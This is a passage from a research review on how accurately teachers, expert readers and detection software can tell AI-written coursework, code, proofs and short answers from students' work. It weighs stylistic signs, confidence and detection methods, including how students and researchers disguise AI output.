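Across seven of the review's studies, which covered personal statements, academic manuscripts, essays and similar texts, accuracy was 58% when weighted by the number of raters. That is close to what teachers achieved in the experiments above. Only two of the review's 30 studies had teachers or trainees judging essays or thesis excerpts, and one of those was Fiedler and Döpke's. In the other, Šindlerová, Vejvodová and Rohlíková (2026) asked 60 trainee teachers to judge essays in the style of a 17-year-old, and the trainees were right 49.9% of the time. The German trainees had also performed at chance, so those results may reflect inexperience.

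Much of the disagreement is over what "reliably" means. The teachers in Waltzer's study were right about 70% of the pairs (95% interval 65% to 74%), so they were almost certainly doing better than chance. But they were wrong about the other three in ten, which is too many for anyone to rely on their judgement in a misconduct case.

### What confidence was worth

Teachers mostly did not know when they were guessing, which makes their moderate accuracy more harmful. In the test by Waltzer and colleagues, participants' accuracy could not be predicted from their confidence beforehand, their confidence ratings after each pair, or their estimates afterwards of how many pairs they had got right.

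Fleckenstein and colleagues measured confidence on a scale from 50% ("I guessed") to 100% ("very sure"), so it can be compared directly with accuracy. The trainees averaged 77% confidence and were right 49% of the time, while the experienced teachers averaged 80% and were right 55% of the time. Neither group was more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. Both were less confident when they called an essay AI-written than when they called it a student's, although the experienced teachers' "AI" verdicts were correct slightly more often (58%) than their "student" verdicts (54%).

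The Durham markers are a partial exception. Their "probably" verdicts were right about half the time, no better than chance, while their "definitely" verdicts were right about 62% to 67% of the time. The difference was only just statistically significant. Similarly, the experts who read German term papers were right 73% of the time when they felt rather sure and 62% when they felt unsure, but they made so few decisions that this difference could easily be due to chance.

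The three teachers in Iowa came closest to judging their own ability correctly. They were 92% confident on average but right 82% of the time, so they made more than twice as many mistakes as they expected.

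## Are proofs, programs and short answers harder to judge than essays?

Short answers are harder to judge than essays because they give markers so little evidence. Programs are not always harder, as markers' accuracy ranges from no better than guessing to better than most teachers achieve with essays. In the only careful study of proofs, almost none of the graders noticed any sign of AI writing.

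An essay on why literature matters can be written in many ways, and each choice of argument or phrase gives a little evidence about who wrote it. A one-line definition or a beginner's program that adds up a list of numbers involves few such choices. *Can AI Recognize Its Own Reflection?* (2025) makes this argument about computing courses, where a problem generally has one correct answer or a set of programs that all do the same job.

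Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out how length matters for a detector that scores every token (a word or piece of a word) and averages the scores. If the scores are equally spread out for human and AI text, their model amounts to

*d′* = *g* × √*n*

where *n* is the number of tokens and *g* is the average gap between the two kinds of text on a single token, in standard deviations, with a correction for the overlap between neighbouring tokens. Cutting an answer to a quarter of its length halves *d′*. If the task also restricts the wording so much that *g* halves, a detector needs four times as much text to get back to where it was.

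Longer text seems to help people only up to a point, and they do not average scores token by token. The experts who compared whole term papers did no better than the teachers who compared single paragraphs. One likely reason is that a student with a stiff, formal style writes that way on every page, so reading more pages doesn't show whether the style is the student's own.

### Proofs

For *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading*, four researchers at ETH Zurich planted solutions by two 2024 models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, in a third-year algorithms course. Students had two weeks for each of two take-home exams, in which they designed algorithms and proved that these worked. The researchers added two AI scripts to 134 student scripts in the first exam and two to 122 in the second. The graders, who were PhD students and top students from earlier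 years, did not know about the experiment.

The researchers asked each model for three answers to every exercise and submitted the best. The unedited answers were easy to tell from students' work because they restated the question, included exploratory reasoning before the solution, and used headings and bullet points. The researchers removed these features and left the mathematics alone. They found that this light editing was enough to disguise the answers, since students' own proofs vary so much in structure and notation. So proofs may be hard to judge for a different reason from one-line answers, because students can and do write them in so many ways that an odd-looking proof isn't suspicious.

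| Exam | Pass mark | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 46%, ahead of 18% of students | 62%, ahead of 36% |
| Second | 60% | 56%, ahead of 6% of students | 92%, ahead of 58% |

One grader voiced suspicion while marking. The others said they could not tell the AI solutions from the students', even after the researchers revealed which were which. Markers at Reading may have missed AI scripts because nobody had warned them, but a lack of warning can't explain why these graders still could not tell the solutions apart after being told. However, each exercise had only two AI solutions, and nobody recorded how often graders suspected real students. A student who pasted in a model's answer without tidying it would also have been easier to catch.

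The graders' main complaint was about "misleading claims", invalid arguments that a model confidently presents as sound. These take longer to check than correct arguments because the grader has to work out exactly where they fail. GPT-4o made misleading claims in six of the eight exercises. Such claims are a poor clue to authorship because students also write confident proofs that don't work. The clue was already becoming less useful in 2024, as o1-preview, released four months after GPT-4o, made misleading claims in only one exercise.

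### Programs

In *Student Mastery or AI Deception?* (Wang, Akins and colleagues, 2023), ten instructors and teaching assistants judged 32 solutions to beginners' Java assignments, 14 of them written by ChatGPT 3.5. On average, they caught 69% of the AI-written programs and wrongly flagged 22% of the students' programs. The paper also gives 69% as the overall accuracy, but those two rates imply about 74%. The rates correspond to a *d′* of about 1.3, higher than in most of the essay experiments. Accuracy varied widely among the ten markers; at least one made no mistakes, and those with more experience did better.

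Professional knowledge of programming was not enough to tell AI-written code from human-written code. *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning* (2024) reports that developers were right 50% of the time in Python and 49.75% in Java. They labelled 41% of ChatGPT's programs as AI-written, and 42% of the programs written by humans. In *ChatGPT Code Detection* (2024), 20 people judged 20 short pieces of Python and did slightly worse than guessing, although nine in ten of them had a master's degree or doctorate.

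The instructors probably did better because they knew the course, like the three teachers in Iowa. An instructor can notice that a beginner has used a method the course hasn't taught yet, while a developer who uses that method every day sees nothing odd. Three markers at Durham also did well at detecting AI work when they blindly marked 50 student and 50 AI submissions for physics coding assignments (Yeadon, Testrow and Peach, 2024, *A comparison of Human, GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 Performance*). The lower quality of the AI work may have helped them, as students averaged 91.9% and outscored every category of AI submission.

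The developers may have missed evidence in the programs. Models fine-tuned on student and AI programs from Python courses classify them with over 99% accuracy, according to *LLM-Based Explainable Detection of LLM-Generated Code in Python Programming Courses* (2026). Detectors built for prose can do worse on code. When Wang and colleagues tried GPTZero on 24 programs, it gave the AI-written ones lower scores than the students'.

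Programming teachers also have similarity tools such as MOSS and JPlag, which compare every program in a class with every other. These are more useful against AI than essay plagiarism software, because a model that answers the same small problem many times starts to repeat itself. Wang and colleagues tested both tools on batches of 100 programs. The tools missed many of the AI-written programs when these made up 5% of a batch, but did much better when they made up 50%. However, the researchers had labelled the AI programs in advance, and counted a program as detected if its closest match was one of those. A teacher without labelled examples would see only that two students' programs were alike, which may be a coincidence on a simple exercise.

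A large C programming course at Purdue University suggests that even heavy AI use may produce few matches in code-similarity checks. Racovan, May and colleagues (2026), in *Argus*, report that staff concluded 267 of 584 students (45.7%) had used AI on at least one assignment in spring 2026. MOSS, a similarity checker, found only two or three suspicious cases per assignment. Copying from classmates may also be becoming less common. *The Clash of Codes*, a study of 1,614 submissions to three assignments, found that on one of them duplication between students fell by 60% from 2022 to 2024, while the 2024 programs closely resembled solutions by ChatGPT and Gemini. The study makes no claim about the cause of the fall.

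The Purdue staff used saved copies of students' work as well as the finished programs. The course server saves a copy each time a student tests their code, and the Argus software searches these copies for untaught features, work finished implausibly fast, and bursts of at least 30 new lines added at 15 or more a minute. Three staff members then reviewed the students with the highest Argus scores. The saved copies often contained more evidence than the final version, and some students' scores dropped sharply just before the deadline, usually because they were deleting the suspicious parts.

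Nobody knows how many of the 267 used AI. Argus gave scores near zero to classes from 2020 and 2022, before these tools were common, which suggests that it seldom flags unaided work. The flagged students also averaged 61.9% in supervised exams, compared with 73.5% for the rest. That supports the flags as a group but is weak evidence against any one student, who might have programmed before or pasted in code from another editor. Staff found innocent explanations like these for four of the 150 highest-scoring students. Courses without such records need other checks, and one instructor quoted in *Editrail* (2026) has teaching assistants ask students a few questions about their solutions.

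### Short answers

Leinonen and Denny (2026), in *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic*, compared different kinds of answer from one first-year programming course in Auckland. GPT-4o wrote the AI answers, and a language model, not a person, rated how likely each answer was to be AI-written. The table converts their results into the chance that the judge would rate an AI answer as more likely to be AI-written than a student answer. Guessing would give 50%.

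| Task | Plain prompt | Told to write like a student | Also told to add typos or bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection of up to several paragraphs | 92% | 73% | 57% |
| First program | 74% | 74% | 82% |
| Second program | 85% | 84% | 76% |
| One-sentence answer | 42% | 36% | 20% |

Programs were harder to judge than undisguised reflections, but disguising them made much less difference. The judge did worse than guessing on the one-sentence answers, because it rated real students' answers as more suspicious than GPT-4o's. The question was which of two programs, identical except for spacing, was easier to read. One student wrote that "the appropriate spacing between parts of the function makes B easier to read", which a model could also have written. The AI answers were on average more than twice as long as the students', so a human marker might have done better than the judge by looking at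 length alone.

This was one question and one judge, so the reversal may not be typical. But *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026) also suggests that brevity and formality can make human feedback look "robotic". Students in one programming course recognised 35% of the feedback written by a large language model and mistook 29% of their instructor's feedback for AI.

Janga and Zhan measured how quickly software loses its grip as texts shrink. They tested three freely available detectors on passages of 10 to 200 tokens, the longest being roughly 150 words. These are the results for the best of the three, Binoculars:

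| Length in tokens | False positive rate, using a threshold set for 200 tokens | True positive rate, using a threshold reset for each length |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.8% | 59% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 29% |
| 50 | 16.7% | 22% |
| 10 | 29.4% | 11% |

The threshold was meant to flag 5% of human texts. An average over a few tokens varies more than an average over many, so short human texts cross the threshold by chance. Resetting the threshold for each length brings false positives back to about 5%, but then the detector misses most of the AI text. The other two detectors failed in the opposite way when they kept the 200-token threshold, flagging under 2% of human texts and hardly any AI texts at 10 tokens.

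Janga and Zhan therefore propose that a detector should sometimes decline to give a verdict. The case for declining is that someone who sees a confident label cannot tell that it rests on a dozen words. They first test the detector on AI texts of each length. If even an optimistic estimate of its true positive rate at a given length falls below a chosen floor, the detector returns "insufficient evidence" for every text of that length. With a floor of 80%, all three detectors declined at every length tested. With a floor of 50%, only Binoculars gave verdicts, and only at 200 tokens.

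The exact lengths will not carry over to coursework, because the human texts were encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews, the AI texts came from two small models, and a better detector would need fewer words. The kind of writing also mattered. At 50 tokens, one detector using a single threshold wrongly flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news passages. But a marker with a one-sentence answer still has the same reason to say "I can't tell". If a student has written many short answers, the marker can at least consider them together.

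### Wrong answers that identify a model

A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, with no wording to judge. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking for evidence of AI use in the mistakes across a set of 20 such answers. Correct answers don't help, because good students give them too.

Every question in their method includes a picture. The researchers choose one wrong answer at random and make small changes to the picture's pixels, meant to push AI assistants towards that answer without changing the question for students. They tune the changes on six open models, then put each altered question to the commercial assistants 30 times. They keep a question only if at least one assistant gives the chosen wrong answer more reliably than an honest student would. Most questions fail this test. Across three collections of 100 questions, the assistants gave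 the chosen wrong answer, on average, to between 2% and 8% of the questions they had previously got right.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assistant gives the planted answer 90% of the time and an honest student would give it 10% of the time. Each planted answer a student gives then multiplies the odds that they copied by nine, and each one they don't give divides the odds by nine. Five matches multiply the odds by 9⁵, or about 59,000, if the answers are independent. They wouldn't be independent if one misconception led an honest student to several planted answers.

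Braun and colleagues built a 20-question assignment to detect copying from Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. They calculate that it would catch at least 95% of students who blindly copied every answer from one of these models, while flagging fewer than 8 honest students in 10,000. No students took the assignment, and the false positive rate depends on five researchers' estimates of how often honest students would choose each planted answer. When they replaced those estimates with a very cautious 50% for every question, the rate rose to about 2%. They recommend treating a match as a reason for review, not as proof.

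The assignment also worked for Gemini 3 Flash, which was not used to design it, but it failed for GPT-5.4. To catch 95% of students copying from GPT-5.4, a teacher would have to set the threshold so low that it also flagged about 26% of honest students. With the original thresholds, the teacher would still accuse very few honest students but would miss more of those who used GPT-5.4.

These fingerprints expire because they depend on how a particular version of a model misreads particular pictures. The misreadings may change with a new version, or when the company changes how the same version processes images, so the researchers say teachers must recalibrate after any such change. Repeating the 30 queries per question costs only about $7 for the three assistants at July 2026 prices. Replacing questions that have stopped working is harder, and will get harder still if models become more difficult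 to mislead. If a model reads the altered picture correctly, it gives the right answer, and a student who copies it looks like any other student who got the question right.

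## Which signs do markers look for, and which of them mean anything?

In an ordinary essay, markers look for signs that a model leaves by itself, because nobody has planted a wrong answer for it to give. Some popular signs do appear more often in AI-written text. But most are weak evidence on their own, a few are more common in human writing, and the better ones stop working as models and writers change. A fault that anyone can check, such as a reference to an article that doesn't exist, is stronger evidence.

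People who feel sure they know the signs often contradict each other. For *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026), Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues surveyed 74 high school students and undergraduates in Vermont and collected 11,882 notices in which Wikipedia editors had marked a page as AI-generated. More than 90% of the students felt they could at least sometimes recognise AI writing. Some said they recognised it by its "flowery language" and others by how "bland" it was. Some looked for mistakes and others for a lack of them, and one student mentioned both extremely formal grammar and grammatical errors. Students mostly associated AI with neutral, unemotional writing, while Wikipedia editors complained that it was opinionated and promotional.

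Morgenstern and colleagues think each group was suspicious of writing that did not suit the setting. People are supposed to sound as if they care in conversation, but not in an encyclopedia. The researchers did not check whether the suspicions were correct. A marker who finds an answer too polished for a first-year student may be reacting in the same way, and that reaction alone doesn't show where the answer came from.

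### How much a sign is worth

To weigh a sign, a marker needs to know how often it occurs in AI-written answers and in human-written ones. Dividing the first frequency by the second gives the likelihood ratio, the number by which finding the sign multiplies the odds that an answer is AI-written.

Suppose a phrase occurs in 40% of AI-written answers and 10% of human-written ones, a likelihood ratio of 4. In the earlier pile of 100 answers, 20 of them AI-written, the odds that an answer is AI-written are 1 to 4, and finding the phrase in it raises them to 1 to 1. The phrase appears in 8 of the 20 AI-written answers and 8 of the 80 human-written ones, so if a marker accused everyone who used it, half of the accused would be innocent.

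Now suppose a second phrase is just as common, again appearing in 40% of AI-written answers and 10% of human ones. If the two phrases occurred independently within each kind of text, finding both would multiply the odds that an answer is AI-written by 16 (4 times 4), making it 80% likely. But signs of style are seldom independent, because someone who likes one formal phrase probably likes others. If both phrases occur together in 30% of AI-written answers and 6% of human ones, finding both multiplies the odds by only 5, and the probability is about 56%, compared with 50% for one phrase alone.

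These numbers are invented, but Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) measured real ones in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*. They used job, dating and holiday-host profiles instead of coursework, and models older than ChatGPT. Readers checked about 7,000 profiles for three kinds of problem, without having to say whether a person or an AI wrote them. The last column follows from the other two.

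| Problem readers noticed | AI-written profiles | Human profiles | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive | 12.7% | 7.1% | 1.8 |
| Nonsensical | 13.6% | 9.6% | 1.4 |
| Grammatical problems | 14.8% | 19.6% | 0.8 |

Even the best of these signs does not quite double the odds that a profile is AI-written. A rule that flagged a profile as AI-written when at least a third of its readers found it repetitive or nonsensical was right 58.8% of the time. Jakesch and colleagues also asked other people directly which profiles were AI-written. Those people were right only 50% to 52% of the time, partly because they also followed intuitions that were useless or backwards.

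Those people also agreed with one another slightly more often than chance would explain, though their judgments were rarely more accurate than chance. This is probably because they shared the same mistaken rules. Two markers who both find an essay suspicious may likewise be making the same mistake, so a second opinion based on the same signs is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Wording and punctuation

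Russell and colleagues asked people to explain their verdicts on newspaper and magazine articles, half of which were written by AI models from 2024. Five of the people were heavy users of AI, and their majority vote was almost always right. Another four seldom or never used AI for writing and did little better than guessing.

The less experienced readers treated almost any fancy word as a sign of AI. That rule failed in the profiles too, where long words and rare word pairs were signs of a human writer. The experienced readers looked for particular words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, more than any other kind of clue.

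Words typical of AI writing can mislead even experienced readers. When the five readers wrongly accused a human writer, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the writer had used a word like "delve". One reader, who relied on such words more than the others, did very well with GPT-4o. When the AI articles came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tends to use different words, the same reader missed six of 30 and wrongly flagged nine of 30 human articles.

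The em dash is now probably the best-known sign, and one of the few that the Vermont students did not contradict each other about. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted em dashes in essays by 12 models. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, DeepSeek V3 used 7.0, and Meta's Llama models used none. Eight published human essays averaged 3.2 but ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so at least one person used far more than GPT-4.1. Student essays may contain fewer than published ones, which would make the sign stronger in coursework, but a marker relying on it would still miss essays written by Llama.

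Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, looked for signs of AI writing that hold across models and kinds of text. They compared human writing with the output of eight models on 14 features, using about 45,000 texts that included encyclopedia pages, research abstracts and stories. Only vocabulary variety and entropy, a measure of how evenly a text uses its different words, consistently separated human from AI writing. Differences in the other features, including sentence length, punctuation and readability, depended heavily on the model or the kind of text.

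AI texts averaged two standard deviations above human ones in vocabulary variety, a large gap compared with those of about 0.7 in the suspicion of the teachers who judged pairs. But a marker can't measure this variety while reading, and the collection contained no student essays. The gap is also of little use for identifying AI-assisted answers. When a model edited a human text, variety rose only slightly and entropy fell, so software that checks for a rise in both would tend to miss a student's essay polished by a model.

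### Structure and correctness

The experienced readers mentioned sentence structure in 36% of their explanations. They looked for constructions such as "not only this but also that", examples that always came in threes, and tidy, hopeful endings that repeated the article's points. One recognised GPT-4o from a conclusion in which a "testament" served "as a beacon of hope and inspiration".

These patterns probably help readers tell AI-written from human-written journalism, but Russell and colleagues counted how often readers mentioned them, not how often they occur in human and AI writing, so nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio from these figures. The ratio may well be lower for student essays, because many students learn at school to finish by summarising what they have written, which professional journalists rarely do.

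Headings, bullet points and bold type are more obvious, and much easier to remove. When Freeburg added a short instruction asking for flowing paragraphs without formatting, all 12 models stopped using these features completely or almost completely, though em dashes often remained. At ETH Zurich, removing such formatting and a few other habits was enough to keep graders from recognising AI-written proofs. Formatting may therefore help markers catch a student who pastes in an AI answer without tidying it, but its absence doesn't show that the student wrote the answer.

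Faultless grammar is a better-supported sign of AI writing than it first appears, but also a weaker one. The less experienced readers thought people were more likely than models to write correctly, when the reverse was true. People judging the profiles were slightly more likely to suspect AI when they saw grammatical problems, although such profiles were less likely to be AI-written. Mikros (2025) also reports in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* that models' grammar is usually more standard than people's.

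Even a sign that points in the right direction can be weak evidence. Readers found no grammatical problem in about 85% of AI-written profiles and 80% of human ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. Clean grammar is too common in human writing to be suspicious. The ratio could be higher for answers students type in a hurry, and lower where they can use a spelling or grammar checker. Mistakes don't clear a student either, since a model will make them on request, as GPT-4 did for Perkins and colleagues.

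### Voice

The best evidence about voice in student essays comes from a University of East Anglia study, *Does ChatGPT write like a student?* (Jiang and Hyland, 2024). The study compared 145 argumentative essays by British students with 145 that GPT-4 wrote on the same topics, such as fox hunting, the lottery and transport. It counted "engagement markers", the words and phrases writers use to address the reader. The students used 17.0 per 1,000 words and ChatGPT used 5.4.

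| Engagement marker | 145 student essays | 145 ChatGPT essays |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the reader ("we need to", "consider") | 478 | 134 |
| Questions | 134 | 6 |
| Appeals to shared knowledge ("of course", "traditionally") | 124 | 93 |
| Personal asides | 91 | 0 |

In a typical aside, one student wrote that the Channel Tunnel would be finished "hopefully in the near future". The same researchers found in *Rhetorical distinctions* (Jiang and Hyland, 2025) that ChatGPT's essays also had fewer hedges, such as "perhaps", fewer words that strengthen a claim, and fewer expressions of attitude.

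In its press release, the University of East Anglia hoped that the findings would help educators spot cheating. They would help less than the totals suggest, because a marker has to judge one essay at a time and many student essays have no asides either. The 91 asides appeared in at most 91 of the 145 student essays, so at least 54 had none. All 145 ChatGPT essays had none. The lack of an aside therefore has a likelihood ratio of at most 145 divided by 54, or 2.7. If 40 students had written all the asides, the ratio would be 1.4.

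An aside would have been a much more informative sign in this collection, where only people wrote them, than it would be now that anyone can ask a model to include some. Jiang and Hyland asked for persuasive academic essays in batches, with 16 at a time on transport, and did not ask the model to write like a student. The student essays are also old, since the tunnel opened in 1994, and today's students may write differently.

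Students will also sound more like ChatGPT if they imitate the research articles on their reading list and follow the advice, often given by teachers and style guides, not to address the reader as "you". Research articles contain fewer engagement markers than either set of essays.

In other kinds of writing, a personal voice may not distinguish people from models at all. People who read the online profiles took "I" and stories about family as signs of a human writer, but neither was reliably linked to who wrote the profile. Jakesch and colleagues then used software to select AI profiles that matched readers' beliefs about human writing. Readers judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles written by people.

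The same beliefs misled readers in both groups in the experiment with articles. The less experienced readers took neutral writing as a sign of AI, and so wrongly accused many human writers. One of the experienced readers took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and mistook most of o1-Pro's articles, which used plenty of both, for human writing.

### Content and faults that anyone can check

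Some signs are in what an answer says. A student may cite an article that doesn't exist, quote someone who never said the words, or use a method the course hasn't taught. Markers at Reading had instructions to look for several of these problems. Russell and colleagues did not test factual accuracy, but their experienced readers mentioned quotations in 22% of explanations, often because every expert quoted in an article seemed to speak the same way.

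A reader can only say how strongly a stylistic sign, such as a fake-sounding quotation, suggests AI, but another person can confirm a fault, such as a quotation that isn't in the source it cites. The same difference appears in an example from *Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026), which presents a detector that highlights suspicious passages and gives reasons. The detector flagged a description of a file-sharing system with two servers, one of them "acting as both the server and the other as the client". Anyone can see that this makes no sense, but a reader can only estimate how likely it is that a model wrote it rather than a confused student.

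An invented reference is probably better evidence of AI than most stylistic signs, because models can produce a convincing author, title and journal for an article that never existed, and students have little reason to invent one. But students misspell names, get years wrong and copy faulty references from other people's lists, so a marker should search for a real source that nearly matches before deciding that a reference is invented. Finding only real references is weak evidence that a student wrote the answer, because models now invent fewer of them.

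Even when a model invented a reference, it may not have written the essay. The student might have asked it only for suggested reading and copied the reference without checking it. The marker can act on the invented reference without establishing who wrote the essay. A claim that rests on a non-existent source has no support, so it can lose marks under an ordinary rubric. Presenting an invented source as real can also be misconduct in itself.

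Material that the course hasn't taught can help a marker who knows the course identify AI-written answers, as it seems to have helped programming instructors. But including it isn't a fault, and a student may have read ahead or studied the subject before.

### The student's earlier work

All the signs so far rely on comparing an answer with what people in general write. A marker who knows the student can instead ask whether that student would have written it. This is fairer to a student who always writes formally, because a formal essay from them would not be surprising.

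Mikros describes the theory behind this in forensic linguistics, where experts compare a disputed text with a suspect's known writing. Everyone has habits of wording, and most of these are unremarkable on their own, but the combination can identify a writer. In the case of the Unabomber, an American serial bomber, 12 expressions linked a manifesto to Ted Kaczynski's other writings. They included "clearly", "presumably" and "at any rate", each of which millions of people use.

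Some evidence suggests that models struggle to copy such combinations. Mikros reports that GPT-4o's imitations of literary authors could still be distinguished from the originals, and that models had difficulty reproducing ordinary people's styles from a few samples. But those results came from statistical comparisons by computer, and they don't show that a teacher could tell the difference from memory. Newer models may also be better at imitating people. In a Japanese collection, o1's writing was closer to human writing than GPT-4o's was.

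A sudden change of style can also have causes other than AI. Students improve, write differently in a lab report than in a reflective essay, and get help from friends, tutors and grammar tools. Even if the student didn't write the answer, the mismatch doesn't show whether another person or a model did. The comparison works only if the earlier work is the student's own, so a supervised piece of similar length and type is a much better reference than last term's coursework, which a model could also have written.

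### Why signs stop working

A likelihood ratio can change because AI writing changes or because human writing does. Both have happened quickly.

The name Emily or Sarah, usually for an invented person, appeared in 63% of the articles that GPT-4o wrote for Russell and colleagues and 70% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Only one of the experienced readers noticed. But o1-Pro, used later in the same experiment, tended to use the names of real people, so looking for Emily would have been little help with its articles. The experienced readers treated dashes as a sign of human writing, but by 2026 the Vermont students treated them as a sign of AI. Companies can also change such patterns deliberately. Freeburg notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged adjusting ChatGPT's use of em dashes.

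People also pick up words from models. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) reports that words characteristic of ChatGPT have become more common in podcast conversation. In an accompanying experiment, people who had encountered certain words through an AI later chose them over alternatives 63% of the time. If the phrase in the invented example spread from 10% to 20% of human answers, its likelihood ratio would fall from 4 to 2 even if the models stayed the same.

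In published research, it is harder to tell imitation of AI style from direct use of AI. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) found that em dashes and a group of AI-associated words became more common in four collections of abstracts after language models arrived. Some authors may have picked up the style, while others may have pasted in AI text. Either way, these signs now appear more often in work published under a human name.

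Signs of AI writing can become less common once they are widely known. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) found that "delve" and "intricate" began to decline in research abstracts after researchers publicly identified them as typical of AI in March and April 2024. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* also found that "delve" rose sharply and then fell, and that many of the adjectives and phrases it tracked peaked and then declined. Better models could explain part of this decline, as could authors deleting words they know will look bad.

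Writers can also give a model the list of signs and tell it to avoid them. Russell and colleagues did this with o1-Pro, using a guide to the clues their experienced readers relied on. The readers then cited vocabulary in 42% of their correct explanations, down from 57% for ordinary o1-Pro articles, so a marker who knew only the well-known AI words would have had fewer clues. As a group, the readers still recognised the articles, partly from habits such as giving too many people the title "Dr." or "Prof."

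Merely warning people about AI detection may change how they write. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, asked 21 people, all with access to the same chatbot, to write short opinion pieces about remote work. Twelve saw a notice that an AI detector would scan their work. Then 251 judges compared pieces by warned and unwarned writers and chose the one they thought a human had written. The judges, who did not know that both writers had access to a chatbot, chose the warned writer in 54.13% of 1,999 comparisons.

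Most people in both groups had pasted in the chatbot's text almost word for word, and the pieces hardly differed in sentence length, contractions or variety of vocabulary. Tabach concludes that the judges noticed something these measures miss. But part of the effect comes from one warned writer who never used the chatbot, and whose two pieces judges took for human 72% and 76% of the time. Without those two pieces, the overall figure drops to about 52%, which could be chance. The 1,999 comparisons also provide much less independent evidence than 1,999 unrelated ones would, because they involved only 41 pieces of writing. The warning may have led a few people to do their own writing rather than teaching the rest to disguise the chatbot's text.

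Honest students adapt as well. Creo and Ranganath describe students so worried about a false accusation that they add typos, simplify their prose, or run their own work through programs advertised as making AI text look human. This makes typos an even less reliable sign of human writing, because an anxious student and a careful cheat may both have added them on purpose.

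## Who can tell the difference, and can it be learned?

A few people recognise AI-written text far more reliably than the teachers in most experiments did. The best evidence comes from the five heavy users of AI whose combined verdicts on newspaper and magazine articles were almost always right. Ordinary readers can also improve if they find out straight away when they are wrong, but in the main experiment on this they still misjudged about a third of the texts.

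### Five readers and 300 articles

Russell and colleagues collected 150 non-fiction articles, mostly under 1,000 words, from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*. For each article, they gave a language model the title, subtitle and approximate length and had it write its own version. They divided the 300 articles into five sets of 60, each half human and half AI. Readers saw the articles one at a time, without titles, and did not know that the articles came in pairs. For each article, readers judged whether a person or an AI had written it, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their judgment in writing.

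The researchers began with five freelancers. Four rarely or never used language models, or did not use them for writing. On the first set, these four identified 56.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones. That is close to guessing, but their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5. The fifth, who edited AI-generated text every day, was almost perfect.

To find more people like the fifth, the researchers approached ten freelance editors or writers who often used language models and had edited text the models produced. Each first judged five articles that at most two of the original five readers had judged correctly. Five of the ten got at least four right and went on to the rest of the first set, where four of them reached the pass mark of 54 out of 60. These four and the original high scorer became the "experts". On the first set, they averaged a true positive rate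 of 92.7% and a false positive rate of 3.3%.

Those averages were bound to be high, because the researchers had chosen the experts partly for doing well on that set. Six of the ten people with the right background did not qualify. Some may have been unlucky, since a person with an 80% chance of judging each difficult article correctly would fail the short test about a quarter of the time. The other four sets are a fairer test, because the researchers picked the experts before testing them on those sets.

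| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, disguised | Human articles wrongly flagged, all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 90% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 97% | 80% | 87% | 90% | 87% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 87% | 100% | 93% | 17% | 0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 1.3% |
| Majority of the five | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 0% |

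The first five columns of figures show the share of AI articles that each reader identified. For the paraphrased set, GPT-4o rewrote its own articles sentence by sentence. For the disguised set, o1-pro was given a guide to the clues the experts used and told to avoid them.

Across the last four sets, the experts correctly identified 85.5% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the human ones. This gives a *d′* of about 2.6, compared with at most 1.0 for the groups of teachers and lecturers discussed earlier. Reader 3, the reader misled by slang and contractions, accounted for 57 of the 87 misses and caught only 5 of the 30 o1-pro articles and none of the disguised ones.

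The majority vote of the five readers was wrong about one of 300 articles, which o1-pro had written. The three readers who relied most on vocabulary and sentence structure did not find enough evidence there to call it AI-written, and they outvoted the other two.

### People against software in early 2025

Only one of the detectors that Russell and colleagues tried, a version of Pangram trained on disguised text, did as well as the panel's majority vote. Both identified 99.3% of the AI articles. Pangram wrongly flagged 4 of the 150 human articles and the panel flagged none, but that difference could easily be luck, since a panel that wrongly flags none of 150 articles could still have a long-run false positive rate of up to about 2%.

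| Judge | AI articles identified | Human articles wrongly flagged | Disguised o1-pro articles identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 99.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Average expert | 86.9% | 5.6% | 74% |
| Pangram, trained on disguised text | 99.3% | 2.7% | 96.7% |
| GPTZero | 85.3% | 0.7% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4o with the experts' guide | 78.0% | 10.7% | 3.3% |
| Binoculars | 66.7% | 1.3% | 6.7% |

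The comparison somewhat favors people because it compares five of them with one program. Over all 300 articles, Pangram was more accurate than any single expert. GPT-4o's poor score on disguised articles, even with the experts' guide, is also an outdated measure of what a prompted model can do. Desai and colleagues cite a September 2026 evaluation by the company Vals AI in which Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were competitive with commercial detectors.

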